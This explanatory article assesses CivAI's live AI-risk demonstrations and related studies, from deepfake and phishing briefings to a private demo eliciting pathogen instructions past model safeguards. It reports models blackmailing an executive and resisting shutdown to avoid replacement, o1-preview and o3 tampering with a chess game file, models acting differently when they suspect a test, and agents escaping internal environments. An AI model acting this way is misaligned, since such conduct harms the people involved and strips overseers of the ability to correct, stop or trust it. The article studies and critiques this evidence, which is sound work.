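# CivAI and the use of live demonstrations to communicate AI risk

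## What is CivAI, and why does it rely on live demonstrations?

The Civic AI Security Program (CivAI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that teaches people what artificial intelligence can do by showing them. Its main products are demonstrations, or demos, which are staged or interactive and show an AI system doing something to inform or persuade an audience. One of the simplest is the Deepfake Sandbox, a web page where visitors make a fake image of themselves in about five seconds. A deepfake is a realistic AI-generated image, recording or video of a real person. CivAI gives other demos live, in briefings for legislators, election officials and civil society groups.

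Many organisations try to inform officials about AI, mostly with reports. CivAI says it makes interactive software "instead of research papers and abstract discussion", because it thinks people get a better sense of a system by using it than by reading about it.

### Founders, money and audiences

Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara, both software engineers, founded CivAI in 2023. They met at Qualia, a real estate software company that Hansen co-founded. In *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* (Pluribus News, May 2025), Hansen recalled that the two had always expected AI to be hugely consequential. The launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 persuaded them that the consequences were only a couple of years off.

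As of December 2026, CivAI's website lists three leaders, and Hansen is not one of them. Hiregowdara is chief executive. Elliot Lewis, who came from venture capital and journalism, is chief of staff, and Andrew Yoon, an early engineer at the technology companies Toast and Highbeam, is head of research. Hansen was CivAI's president in 2024 and worked 40 hours a week without pay, according to that year's tax filing, available on Siviq, a website about nonprofits' finances.

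The same filing shows that CivAI took in $993,598 in contributions in 2024, up from $36,000 the year before, and spent $406,955. Its two employees gave more than 60 presentations that year. Each would have cost less than $7,000 even if the whole budget had gone to presentations, and the budget also paid for building the software. The largest later sum on public record is the $600,000 in general support recommended in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Twelve evaluators advised the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on grants in that round, and the fund cautions that some recommendations may never become grants. Many of the other recipients work on the dangers of advanced AI, including Palisade Research, a nonprofit that also stages AI demonstrations and for which the round recommended $1.13 million. These figures don't contradict CivAI's description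 of itself as independent, but at least one of its likely backers already takes AI risk very seriously.

CivAI says it has given more than 100 briefings since its founding, and it doesn't charge civil society groups for them. Its audiences have included staff of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (the US standards agency), a multistate working group of lawmakers studying AI regulation, police officials from the Washington area, and AARP, the association for older Americans. The founders have also testified to Texas legislators. In May 2024, Arizona election officials and reporters watched CivAI's demos of election manipulation during an exercise in which the reporters played election officials for a day, according to the list of coverage in CivAI's *Press*.

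CivAI's public and private demos cover different subjects. Fast Forward's job-board profile of the organisation, *CivAI*, lists deepfakes, election interference and loss of control among the subjects of the public demos, and AI-enabled bioweapons and mass surveillance among those of the private demos for policymakers. CivAI also publishes written articles, some with partners such as the National League of Cities and the National Center for State Courts.

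### The theory of change

A theory of change is an organisation's account of how its activities are supposed to lead to the results it wants. CivAI's public statements add up to a chain of four claims:

1. People who make decisions about AI have an outdated picture of it.
2. Research papers and abstract discussion do not correct that picture.
3. First-hand interaction does correct it.
4. People who understand AI make better decisions.

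The founders have come closest to stating the first claim. Hiregowdara told Pluribus News of a hope that policy would reflect the technology's present state and not "some outdated impression of it". In principle, the claim is easy to check by asking officials what current systems can do and comparing their answers with what the systems do. It is less obvious than it sounds, because legislators had already heard of the problem. When CivAI presented in Sacramento in May 2025, 25 states had laws on election deepfakes, and California's governor had signed at least 17 bills on generative AI in 2024. If legislators' understanding was out of date, they were probably wrong about details, such as how cheap a convincing fake had become or how little skill it took.

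CivAI implies the second claim more than it argues for it. Testing it would require giving some people a good memo and others the demo, with the same facts in both, and comparing the results. The second claim matters even if the third holds. If demos teach people a great deal but a memo teaches them just as much, there is little reason to send two engineers to Sacramento instead of emailing the memo.

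The third claim depends heavily on the word "correct". On its home page, CivAI promises "gut-level understanding" and demos that strive for "aha" moments. Those phrases describe how it feels to learn something, and people can have that feeling while moving from one mistake to another. For example, a legislator might go from thinking voice cloning is science fiction to assuming that most phone calls are fake. Testing the claim would require asking people factual questions before and after a demonstration, including some for which the reassuring answer is correct.

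The fourth claim requires someone to decide what counts as a better decision. The founders say they leave that to the audience. They told Pluribus News that they do not pitch lawmakers on particular policies and want to provide a "foundational education". CivAI's 2024 tax filing also reports no lobbying. But its mission statement has a political direction, because CivAI hopes for a world that holds AI developers responsible for the costs they impose on others. Its staff have also become steadily more explicit outside the briefings. In October 2025 CivAI told NBC News that the United States needs an independent regulator to make sure AI companies prevent catastrophic misuse. In August 2026 it argued in the *Wall Street Journal* for policies to limit the risks of powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. By that autumn most of the entries on its press list were comments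 on the news, and in one television interview it called for urgent regulation. A legislator who looks up the presenters will find out what they would like done, though none of this shows that the briefings contain a hidden pitch. CivAI's views on which decisions are better also make it hard to measure whether its briefings lead to better ones.

CivAI also calls its work a new kind of evidence, "simple, intuitive, and incontrovertible because users can interact with it firsthand". The phrase appeared in *AI Safety Institute Consortium* (2024), a page about CivAI joining a group of organisations convened by the US government, and it is still on CivAI's website.

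The reader of a paper has to trust that the researchers ran the experiment as described and did not pick the one example that worked. Someone who types in a name of their own choosing and watches the result appear needs much less trust, because the presenter could not have prepared that result in advance. But the user can reasonably be sure only that this software produced this output from this input. They did not see how the builders wrote the software's standing instructions or what the builders tried and discarded. The demonstration also does not show whether criminals are doing this to people like the user.

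### The Sacramento presentation

The best-documented CivAI briefing took place in Sacramento in mid-May 2025, before legislative staff. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy and Common Cause California sponsored it. Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, a Democrat and technology entrepreneur who sits on the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, agreed to let CivAI use his likeness.

The presenters start with information about a person that anyone can find on the web, such as a LinkedIn profile. To clone a voice, they also need a recording of it, which is easy to find for a politician. They then run this material only through publicly available AI tools. This restriction matters to the argument because it means the audience is watching something a stranger with an internet connection could attempt.

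The demos produce phishing emails, which imitate a trusted sender to get a password or money out of the reader. A mass-mailed phishing email is often easy to spot because it could be addressed to anybody. One that mentions the reader's real employer and job is harder to dismiss, but writing it used to require some research on each victim. A language model can do that work in seconds, which is why CivAI says that AI is making phishing attacks larger in scale, more sophisticated and much cheaper. The demos also produce compromising deepfake images, a clone of the person's voice, and news articles that put the person in a scandalous light. (For an audience in Massachusetts the year before, CivAI had made up the headline "Massachusetts Aide Fired for Leaking Sensitive Data to China".) One demo was aimed at voters rather than an individual, with fake news stories and tweets about polling stations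 closing on Election Day because of threats.

Lowenthal called the copies of his voice and image "strikingly accurate" and the presentation "a wake-up call for policymakers", and concluded that regulation was falling far behind the technology. His reaction is good evidence that the clones were accurate, since few people know a voice better than its owner. It is weaker evidence for the theory of change, because Lowenthal already worked on these questions and had volunteered for the part, and nobody has reported what the staffers in the room believed before or after. His conclusion about regulation is also a political judgement that the clones cannot establish by themselves, since someone else could watch the same demo and decide that existing fraud law covers it.

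Michael Moore, the chief information security officer for the Arizona secretary of state's office, gives a second account that is in some ways more useful than Lowenthal's, because Moore has seen many audiences react and Lowenthal can speak only for one. CivAI gave Moore its training tool, and Moore presented it to election officials from all 15 of the state's counties and to three or four other secretaries of state's offices. The method therefore does not depend on the founders presenting it themselves. Moore told Pluribus News that "a lot more people" respond to it with some version of "I really get it now". That implies a comparison with other ways of training, but Moore gave no numbers, and people's own reports do not show that they understood.

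### Why the viewer is the target

Moore also briefly explained why the method may work: "If I make a deepfake of you, that changes you." CivAI could show every audience the same fake video of a celebrity, which would take less work and demonstrate the same technology, but the viewers would not be its subject.

A demonstration that targets the viewer is more vivid and harder to dismiss than one that targets a celebrity. People who watch a fake of a film star can tell themselves that it took hours of studio footage, or that nobody would bother to do it to a county clerk. A county clerk who sees a convincing fake of themselves would find both hard to believe. Personalised demonstrations are also a harder test of the software, because viewers know their own faces and job histories in detail. If an email gets a supervisor's name wrong, the person it targets will notice at once, while a room full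 of strangers would not.

This approach still has limits. A legislator leaves far more speech on the public record than most people do, so a good clone of Lowenthal is weaker evidence of how well the tools would work on a private citizen. Being the target also shows viewers what an attack would be like, but not how likely one is. Viewers can easily confuse the two, particularly when they have just seen a scandalous picture of themselves.

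CivAI shows the complete set of emails, articles and voices aimed at one living person only in its briefings. The public version of its phishing demo uses a celebrity or a fictional character as the victim, presumably so that nobody can use the page to write attacks on people they know. Visitors to the website can still make a deepfake of themselves.

### What a single case can establish

The Sacramento demo is an existence proof, which shows that something can happen but not how often. If a staffer believed that nobody could fake the Assemblymember's voice well enough to impress people who know it, one good clone refuted that belief. Demos are best at refuting claims that something never happens, because a single counterexample disproves them.

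They do much worse with frequency, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose an AI system produces some startling behaviour with probability $p$ on each attempt. Someone who makes $n$ independent attempts will see it at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is only 1% and the builder of a demo tries 300 times, the chance of getting at least one striking example is about 95%. The audience cannot tell from that example alone whether the system behaves that way rarely or every time. They would need to know how many attempts the builder made and what happened in the rest.

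Live interaction helps somewhat here. If a hundred visitors each try to make a deepfake of themselves and nearly all succeed, their results show that the tool is reliable, but not how many fraudsters use such tools or how many victims are fooled. Pluribus News mentioned several real incidents, including staged kidnappings and a fake video of former Argentine president Mauricio Macri during a local election in Buenos Aires. These prove that people do use deepfakes to deceive, but a handful of reported cases doesn't measure how common the practice is.

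It also matters whether a demo shows a capability or a propensity. A capability is what an AI system can do when someone tries to make it do so. Voice cloning is a capability, because the software could copy Lowenthal's voice when the presenters wanted it to. A propensity is what an AI system tends to do in a given kind of situation. Another CivAI demo puts ethical, social and political questions to 20 leading models. It found that the Grok models, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, consistently preferred Musk to Mahatma Gandhi. This propensity is interesting because the preference was consistent, which CivAI could show only by asking repeatedly.

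For fraud and disinformation, officials mostly need to know what the AI itself can do, because the criminal supplies the intention. The deepfake and phishing demos are therefore fairly strong evidence, since they show that the capability exists. CivAI's public collection also includes a demo in which models reason about blackmail and carry it out to avoid shutdown. Because the model makes the harmful choice in that demo, a viewer will also want to know how often models choose blackmail and under what conditions.

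## How much do CivAI's most alarming demonstrations prove?

Anyone can run CivAI's blackmail demo on its website, but CivAI shows another alarming demo only in private. In January 2026, TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* described an app in which Hansen got popular AI models to produce what looked like detailed instructions for making dangerous pathogens. By then, CivAI had shown the app about two dozen times in Washington, to lawmakers' offices, national security officials and congressional committees.

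### The private pathogen demo

The models were Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from an older generation. Companies had since tightened their safeguards, the training and filters meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests. The TIME reporter, who is not a biologist, could not tell whether the instructions would have worked. A Google spokesperson said the company could not verify the research without reviewing it, and that a weapons expert should assess the prompts and responses. Anthropic had already asked independent experts how much its models could help a novice, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fallen below the company's threshold for danger. Hiregowdara said outside biology and virology experts had checked the output for CivAI and found the steps "by and large correct".

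All of these people could be right, because they were talking about different things. A staffer who leaves the briefing worried about a pandemic probably believes four claims:

- The model answers the request.
- The answer is correct.
- A novice could carry it out.
- The novice would get further with AI than with a search engine and published papers.

The demo shows that the models answered, but the audience has to rely on CivAI's account of what its experts said to judge whether the answers were correct. TIME didn't report how many experts there were or what errors they found. The errors matter because "by and large correct" is a low standard for a long procedure. If each step of a 20-step procedure independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 36%. A trained biologist might notice and fix a wrong step that a novice might miss.

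The demo involves no novice and no comparison with other sources, so it cannot support the last two claims. Anthropic's finding is relevant to them, although Anthropic was judging its own product. CivAI's reply about accuracy doesn't address that finding, because correct instructions can still be too hard for a beginner to follow.

The age of the models is a weaker objection than it appears, because CivAI did not need an obsolete model to get an answer. Gross (2025), in *AI is making it easier for bad actors to create biosecurity threats*, described an earlier demonstration with Claude Sonnet 4, which was a current model at the time. But Hansen told Gross that an attacker would still need laboratory equipment and rare materials, a substantial concession about what a novice could carry out.

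### What the demo can refute

Hiregowdara told TIME about a meeting with senior national security staff at a congressional office. Two weeks earlier, a major AI company's lobbyists had told them that the company had guardrails to prevent this kind of behaviour. The staff were shocked to see a model do it.

If the lobbyists meant that none of the company's models would answer such a request, a single answer from one of those models proves them wrong. This is true whether or not the instructions work, because the guardrails were supposed to stop the model from giving any. The demo also let the staff compare the confident assurance they had already heard in person with what they saw, which a report could not easily do.

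TIME did not name the company in this anecdote, though, so the lobbyists may have represented a competitor of the firms whose models CivAI showed. They may also have been describing only the company's newest models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that weak safeguards were not peculiar to CivAI's setup. Novices in the study used a range of 2025 models to work on difficult biology problems, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potentially dangerous uses.

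### Testing whether AI helps novices

Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than with other available resources. To measure it, researchers recruit people who lack the relevant skills and randomly assign them to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups attempt the same task, and graders score the results without knowing who had AI. The AI group's success rate indicates whether novices can do the task with AI, and the gap between the groups indicates how much the AI helped. For safety, researchers have participants write plans or do harmless laboratory work instead of making a real weapon.

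*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of its 77 members (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people (6.6%) who had only the internet.

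The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a modest effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI slightly hindering novices, having no effect or giving them useful help, but they make a tenfold improvement very unlikely for those models.

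Hiregowdara told TIME that people wrongly assume AI lacks tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that comes from working in a laboratory, when it is really "super helpful for that". *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran it, reports some signs that AI helped with tasks that need tacit knowledge, but far too little to support "super helpful".

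Experts had also expected more from the trial. Before it began, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the results. Active Site says many experts had predicted a larger effect and were surprised. If specialists overestimated how much good answers would help a beginner, congressional staff who have just watched a model produce a page of fluent instructions could easily do the same.

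Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it had. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People at a CivAI briefing resemble the group without AI, because they see how capable the model looks but never have to make its advice work.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives a less reassuring explanation for the result. It re-examines the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task, which required choosing materials on a computer before any laboratory work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 had used materials and a method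 that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, or 41% of those 29, so a lack of laboratory skill explains fewer of the failures than it first seemed to.

The models in the trial were newer than those in the demo TIME saw and still made serious mistakes, so CivAI needs more than a general assurance of correctness. However, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, so a trial with current models might find more uplift. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also warn against relying on inexperience for security, because they think the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

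Outside the laboratory, results depend heavily on the task. Zhang and colleagues found that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI on biology problems they could solve at a computer (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The effect is large, but the study involved 57 people who answered questions and did not handle cells.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested an Amazon model before its release by having experts grade attack plans written by 527 non-experts. The graders, who did not know which plans involved AI, rated 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans as containing expert-level instruction, yet the study found no material uplift in biology. The CivAI demo leaves open almost exactly this possibility, that a model can give expert-quality instructions without making novices' plans much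 better than those they could write with a search engine. The test for "material" was strict, however. The improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least 10% of the scoring scale, both for people writing a plan from scratch and for people revising one. Only plans for radiological weapons met this standard, and Amazon added safeguards and retested the model before wider release.

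Two smaller trials add little evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) was a pilot with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory biology, and Hong and colleagues list it among studies with ten participants or fewer. In the newest trial, described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using either an AI model called Beam or a rival, Kimi K3. The report concludes that neither model offers material uplift. The trial cannot establish this, because it was too small to reach statistical significance and because participants relied solely on their assigned model, which left no way to tell whether either model is better than the internet.

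The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies, so averaging these results would be a mistake. These trials also mostly tested novices. Someone with a biology degree and access to a laboratory might gain more from the same advice, because they could recognise mistakes and would already know how to use the equipment.

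### Secrecy and outside checking

CivAI has good reason to keep the pathogen demo private. Hansen told Gross that CivAI wants to avoid inspiring attacks, and a full transcript might help an attacker. But neither Google nor independent scientists can check a transcript they have not seen. Most people who see the demo are officials, who are no better able to judge the biology than TIME's reporter was.

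CivAI could publish the results of a check without publishing the instructions. Gupta and colleagues similarly described their graders' qualifications, scoring rules and average scores but withheld the attack plans. CivAI could ask several experts to score its transcripts alongside flawed ones, without telling them which were which, and report how many serious errors they found. This would not test what a novice could do, but it would give officials firmer evidence than "by and large correct".

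CivAI offers the public a substitute. On its page *How Far Will AI Go?*, visitors pick a topic, such as hiding an affair with a coworker, and a model writes instructions. CivAI chose topics that are unethical but not meaningfully dangerous or illegal. The page solves the secrecy problem, since anyone can check that the models comply, but it does so by testing a different kind of request. A model that helps someone hide an affair may still refuse to help them make a virus.

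On the same page, CivAI estimates the number of people who could cause serious harm at 30,000 in 2022, 200,000 in 2026 and 1.5 million in 2028. It then assumes that 0.001% of them would do so, which gives zero, two and 15 people. When Gross reported these figures in August 2025, they referred to people who could recreate a virus like polio, and 200,000 was already the number for "today". The demo cannot support the nearly sevenfold increase from 2022 to 2026, because it doesn't measure what any person can do. The laboratory trial doesn't support the estimate either, though it doesn't refute it, since Hong and colleagues studied beginners and CivAI's worldwide count presumably includes people with some training.

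### The blackmail replication

Visitors to CivAI's *When AI Chooses Harm Over Failure* press a button and watch a model act as Alex, an email agent at a fictional company called SummitBridge. At 4:53 p.m., Alex reads that the new chief technology officer will wipe it at 5 p.m. and install a replacement. It then finds emails revealing the officer's affair. In the outcome CivAI describes, Alex weighs its options and threatens to expose him.

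The scenario comes from a 2025 study by Anthropic, which uses the name agentic misalignment for a model acting harmfully on its own initiative to protect its goal or avoid replacement. Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times on each of 16 models. In the main version, the model had instructions to serve American interests, and the company was replacing it with a system that had different goals. In a second version, the model had no assigned goal and its replacement had the same priorities. The blackmail rates for half of the models show how much this change mattered:

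| Model | Conflicting goal and replacement | Replacement only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

CivAI tells visitors that nearly all the models resorted to blackmail. That is true of the main version of Anthropic's experiment, but "nearly all" includes models that did it anywhere from 10% to 96% of the time. When the models faced replacement but had no conflicting goal, seven of the 16 blackmailed in 6% of runs or fewer. When Anthropic removed both the threat and the conflict, none of them blackmailed anyone.

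Anthropic also built the scenario to get this result. Its researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often, and they ruled out other options by implying that honest persuasion had failed and that the board was unreachable. They acknowledged that placing the affair so close to the shutdown might have made models more likely to use it, by suggesting that it was there to be used. At the time, Anthropic knew of no case of this behaviour in real use.

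CivAI passes on much of this. It explains on its page that the researchers constructed artificial conditions, that models generally prefer ethical solutions when available, and that these exact scenarios are unlikely in practice. However, it also says that the live demo "confirms" Anthropic's findings, while the rates on the page are Anthropic's and CivAI gives no run counts of its own. A visitor who runs the demo once can confirm that a model sometimes blackmails, but not how often.

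The page also reports that two later models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, did not blackmail. Their written reasoning identified the situation as a test, which Sonnet 4.5 described as "specifically designed to see if I'll compromise my ethics". CivAI points out that this makes it hard to tell whether a model has good values or behaves well only because it is being observed. Anthropic had earlier found some support for that concern. When told to consider whether it was in a test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. This comparison is uncertain because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour. CivAI's page covers no models after late 2025, so as of December 2026 it does not show how current models behave.

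### Is an unrealistic scenario still evidence?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who often writes about language models, criticised Anthropic's study for lacking a clear threat model. He argued that to show a real danger, researchers should describe a situation that could actually happen, show that a model in it would receive similar text and respond similarly, and show that the response would do harm. He found SummitBridge so bizarre that he could not work out what its real equivalent would be.

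He then wrote three versions meant to be more plausible, in which a company was only switching one feature of its product from Claude Opus 4 to an OpenAI model. He made the employees more professional and removed the suspicious rush. Across 30 runs, ten per version, he counted one case of blackmail, but the model accepted the switch without resistance in only about half. In others it leaked the affair to employees or invented technical reasons why the change was unsafe. He found this more alarming than Anthropic's results because he could imagine a real company feeding similar emails to a model.

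The prompt, which is the text given to a model, also included an instruction to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When nostalgebraist deleted that instruction from one of his versions, he saw no self-preservation in ten runs. The sample is small, but chance is a poor explanation for the change, because a model that still resisted half the time would go ten runs without resisting only about once in a thousand attempts. The same deletion did not stop the blackmail in Anthropic's original scenario, so the instruction cannot explain all of the behavior.

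Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the study, agreed that the setting was unrealistic but defended it as an existence proof. Anthropic had trained its models not to do things like blackmail even in strange situations, and nobody in the scenario told them to, so the training had failed in at least one place and researchers could study why. Hubinger accepted that the models were probably continuing the text the way such a story usually goes, but he did not think that excused them, because a model that will blackmail someone whenever its surroundings resemble fiction still has a problem.

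That is a good defence of the experiment, but a weaker one of showing it to the public. A safety researcher wants to know whether there are any cases where training fails, while a legislator mostly wants to know whether the AI agents that companies are installing will behave like this. Hubinger said that most current models were pretty well aligned on most normal prompts. He also described the blackmail without a goal conflict as pure self-preservation, whereas Anthropic was more cautious in its published account and suspected a mixture of self-preservation, faulty reasoning and distrust of the setup.

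CivAI's format could help with this problem. A page could let visitors delete the goal, remove the deadline or change an instruction, and then show them the results of a hundred runs for each choice. Visitors could then see which details produce the blackmail.

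## How does Palisade Research's work compare, and is its evidence selected to alarm?

Palisade Research, the nonprofit that shared a funding round with CivAI, already works in roughly this way. Its researchers set models a task, vary the instructions, publish the results of hundreds or thousands of runs, and take those results to officials in Washington. In a fundraising appeal for 2026, Palisade describes its purpose as reducing "civilization-scale risks from agentic AI systems", meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Its head of research, Volkov (2025), writes in *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade*, "We build demonstrations of AI risks for policymakers and the public."

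In practice, Palisade differs from CivAI mainly in how much an outsider can check. When Palisade runs an experiment, an independent service records every exchange with the model, so nobody can alter the transcripts afterwards. Palisade keeps the data with the code, and the paper includes only what is in that collection. A reader who doubts a figure in a chart can trace it to the scores for each run and then to the transcripts. Volkov says one critic withdrew a widely shared attack on Palisade after seeing the data. CivAI offers nothing comparable for its pathogen or blackmail demos. Palisade can share its data more easily, though, because a transcript of a model breaking the rules of chess won't help anyone make a virus.

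Some of Palisade's work measures capability. For example, Palisade entered GPT-5 in elite hacking competitions, where the model outperformed 93% of the human competitors. Palisade's best-known studies are about propensity, meaning what models tend to do. Critics have asked whether those studies were fair tests and whether Palisade chose them because the results would look bad, but the public record doesn't settle either question.

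### The chess study

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Volkov, Jeffrey Ladish (Palisade's director) and two colleagues asked AI models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human or any model in the study. The prompt included the sentence "Your task is to win against a powerful chess engine", explained how to submit moves, and invited the model to look around first. The model's computer held the record of the game, and the prompt did not forbid changing that record.

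TIME published the first results in February 2025. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to win by interfering with the game in 37% of trials, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so in 11%. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of trials. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers gave them hints, and two newer OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini, did not try at all. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that, in the paper's August 2025 version, a later OpenAI model, o3, interfered in 88% of its runs and never won a normal game.

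*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that Palisade defined a hack broadly. The definition included unexpected moves, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse the chess engine, but a model that is bad at chess also makes unexpected moves. In the version of Palisade's work that Summerfield and colleagues read, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, and they accepted that this justified saying it "often" hacks. DeepSeek R1 tried this in only 8%.

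In *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, López quotes Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, as saying that it is "anthropomorphizing wildly" to give a model a task and then call it cheating when the model uses the moves available. López adds that there would be a real alignment problem if the researchers had told the models to follow the rules and they had still broken them. TIME's story does not include the claim about consciousness in López's title.

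The pseudonymous commenter 1a3orn argued the point at more length on LessWrong, a forum where people often debate AI risk. In 1a3orn's view, most people take hacking to mean defeating the security of something you were supposed to stay out of and gaining an advantage that everyone agrees is unfair. In Palisade's setup, the model had access to the unprotected files, and no tournament was at stake. 1a3orn argued that someone locked in a room and told that the only way out was to beat a chess engine would not be a cheat for editing the game.

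1a3orn also imagined hiring landscapers, waving an arm at some scattered branches and asking them to clear up the mess. If they demolish a white gazebo nearby, something is wrong with the landscapers, but if they throw out an unlabelled sculpture made of branches, the instructions were bad.

Other commenters replied that ambiguous instructions are what specification gaming is about. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", which doesn't require malice. In a standard example, a simulated racing boat got points for collecting power-ups, so it circled to collect them and never finished the race. People also give AI agents real instructions much like Palisade's, such as to make failing software tests pass and not stop until they do. Evidence for the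 general worry is also no longer limited to a board game. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked real companies.

This reply supports the paper's title better than it supports the word "hacking". The experiment shows that a model with a loosely worded goal may reach it in a way nobody wanted. But Palisade also linked the result to whether AI systems are trustworthy, and that inference works only if the models could tell that the user wanted an ordinary game. Ladish thinks this was fairly clear, because nearly all chess games follow the standard rules and most models left the game alone when given the same prompt. During one game, o1-preview wrote that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", which fits either reading.

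Telling the models not to cheat would help distinguish between the two readings. Palisade removed the invitation to look around in some runs, and o3 still interfered, but Ladish described a plain instruction against cheating as something to try later.

### The shutdown study

Palisade's shutdown experiments do include an explicit instruction, which makes them better evidence. They test for shutdown resistance, which is when a model interferes with a mechanism that would turn it off. The model works through a series of simple maths problems and is told partway through that requesting the next one will shut down its machine. It can request the problem anyway and leave the task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown and carry on.

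Palisade announced its first results in May 2025. When the prompt did not tell models to allow shutdown, o3 interfered with it in 79 of 100 runs, OpenAI's codex-mini in 30, Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in three, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). A preprint followed in September. The journal version, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models.

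How often the models resisted shutdown depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the rates for the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, which at first resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. A user message telling them to comply with shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers made clear that Grok 4 should shut down even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% only when it was told that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction".

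Schlatter and colleagues were surprised that models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it came from the user. In the worst case, a model explicitly told not to interfere interfered anyway in 97% of runs.

An outsider has reproduced the basic effect on a small scale. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, a participant used Palisade's code to test o4-mini 100 times and found that it resisted shutdown in about 15% of runs. Palisade had reported 23.4% for the same model and prompt.

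Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, examined whether the models were protecting themselves or were just unsure which instruction took priority. They rebuilt the setup and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, a stricter measure than Palisade's. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of runs at first and in 84% when the user told it to allow shutdown. When the researchers also told it that this instruction took precedence over all others and explained how to comply, it complied in all 1,000 runs. With the same wording, o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting. BlueDot's participant saw no resistance in 100 runs with similar wording, though so few runs can't rule out a true rate of up to about 3%.

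Two more tests make a survival instinct look unlikely as the main cause. The models still complied when they learned that they would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. They also complied every time the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers, when it no longer interfered with the task. Gemini's written reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the experiment is evidence that unclear instructions can cause accidents, and weak evidence that models pursue aims of their own. They did not claim that their wording would work in general.

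Palisade tried the same wording on other models, and some still resisted. The two groups largely agree on the cause, though. Ladish says that he and Nanda both attribute the behaviour substantially to something like a drive to complete the task, and that Palisade never claimed it came from a general wish to survive. Palisade mentioned incomplete tasks in the title of the journal version.

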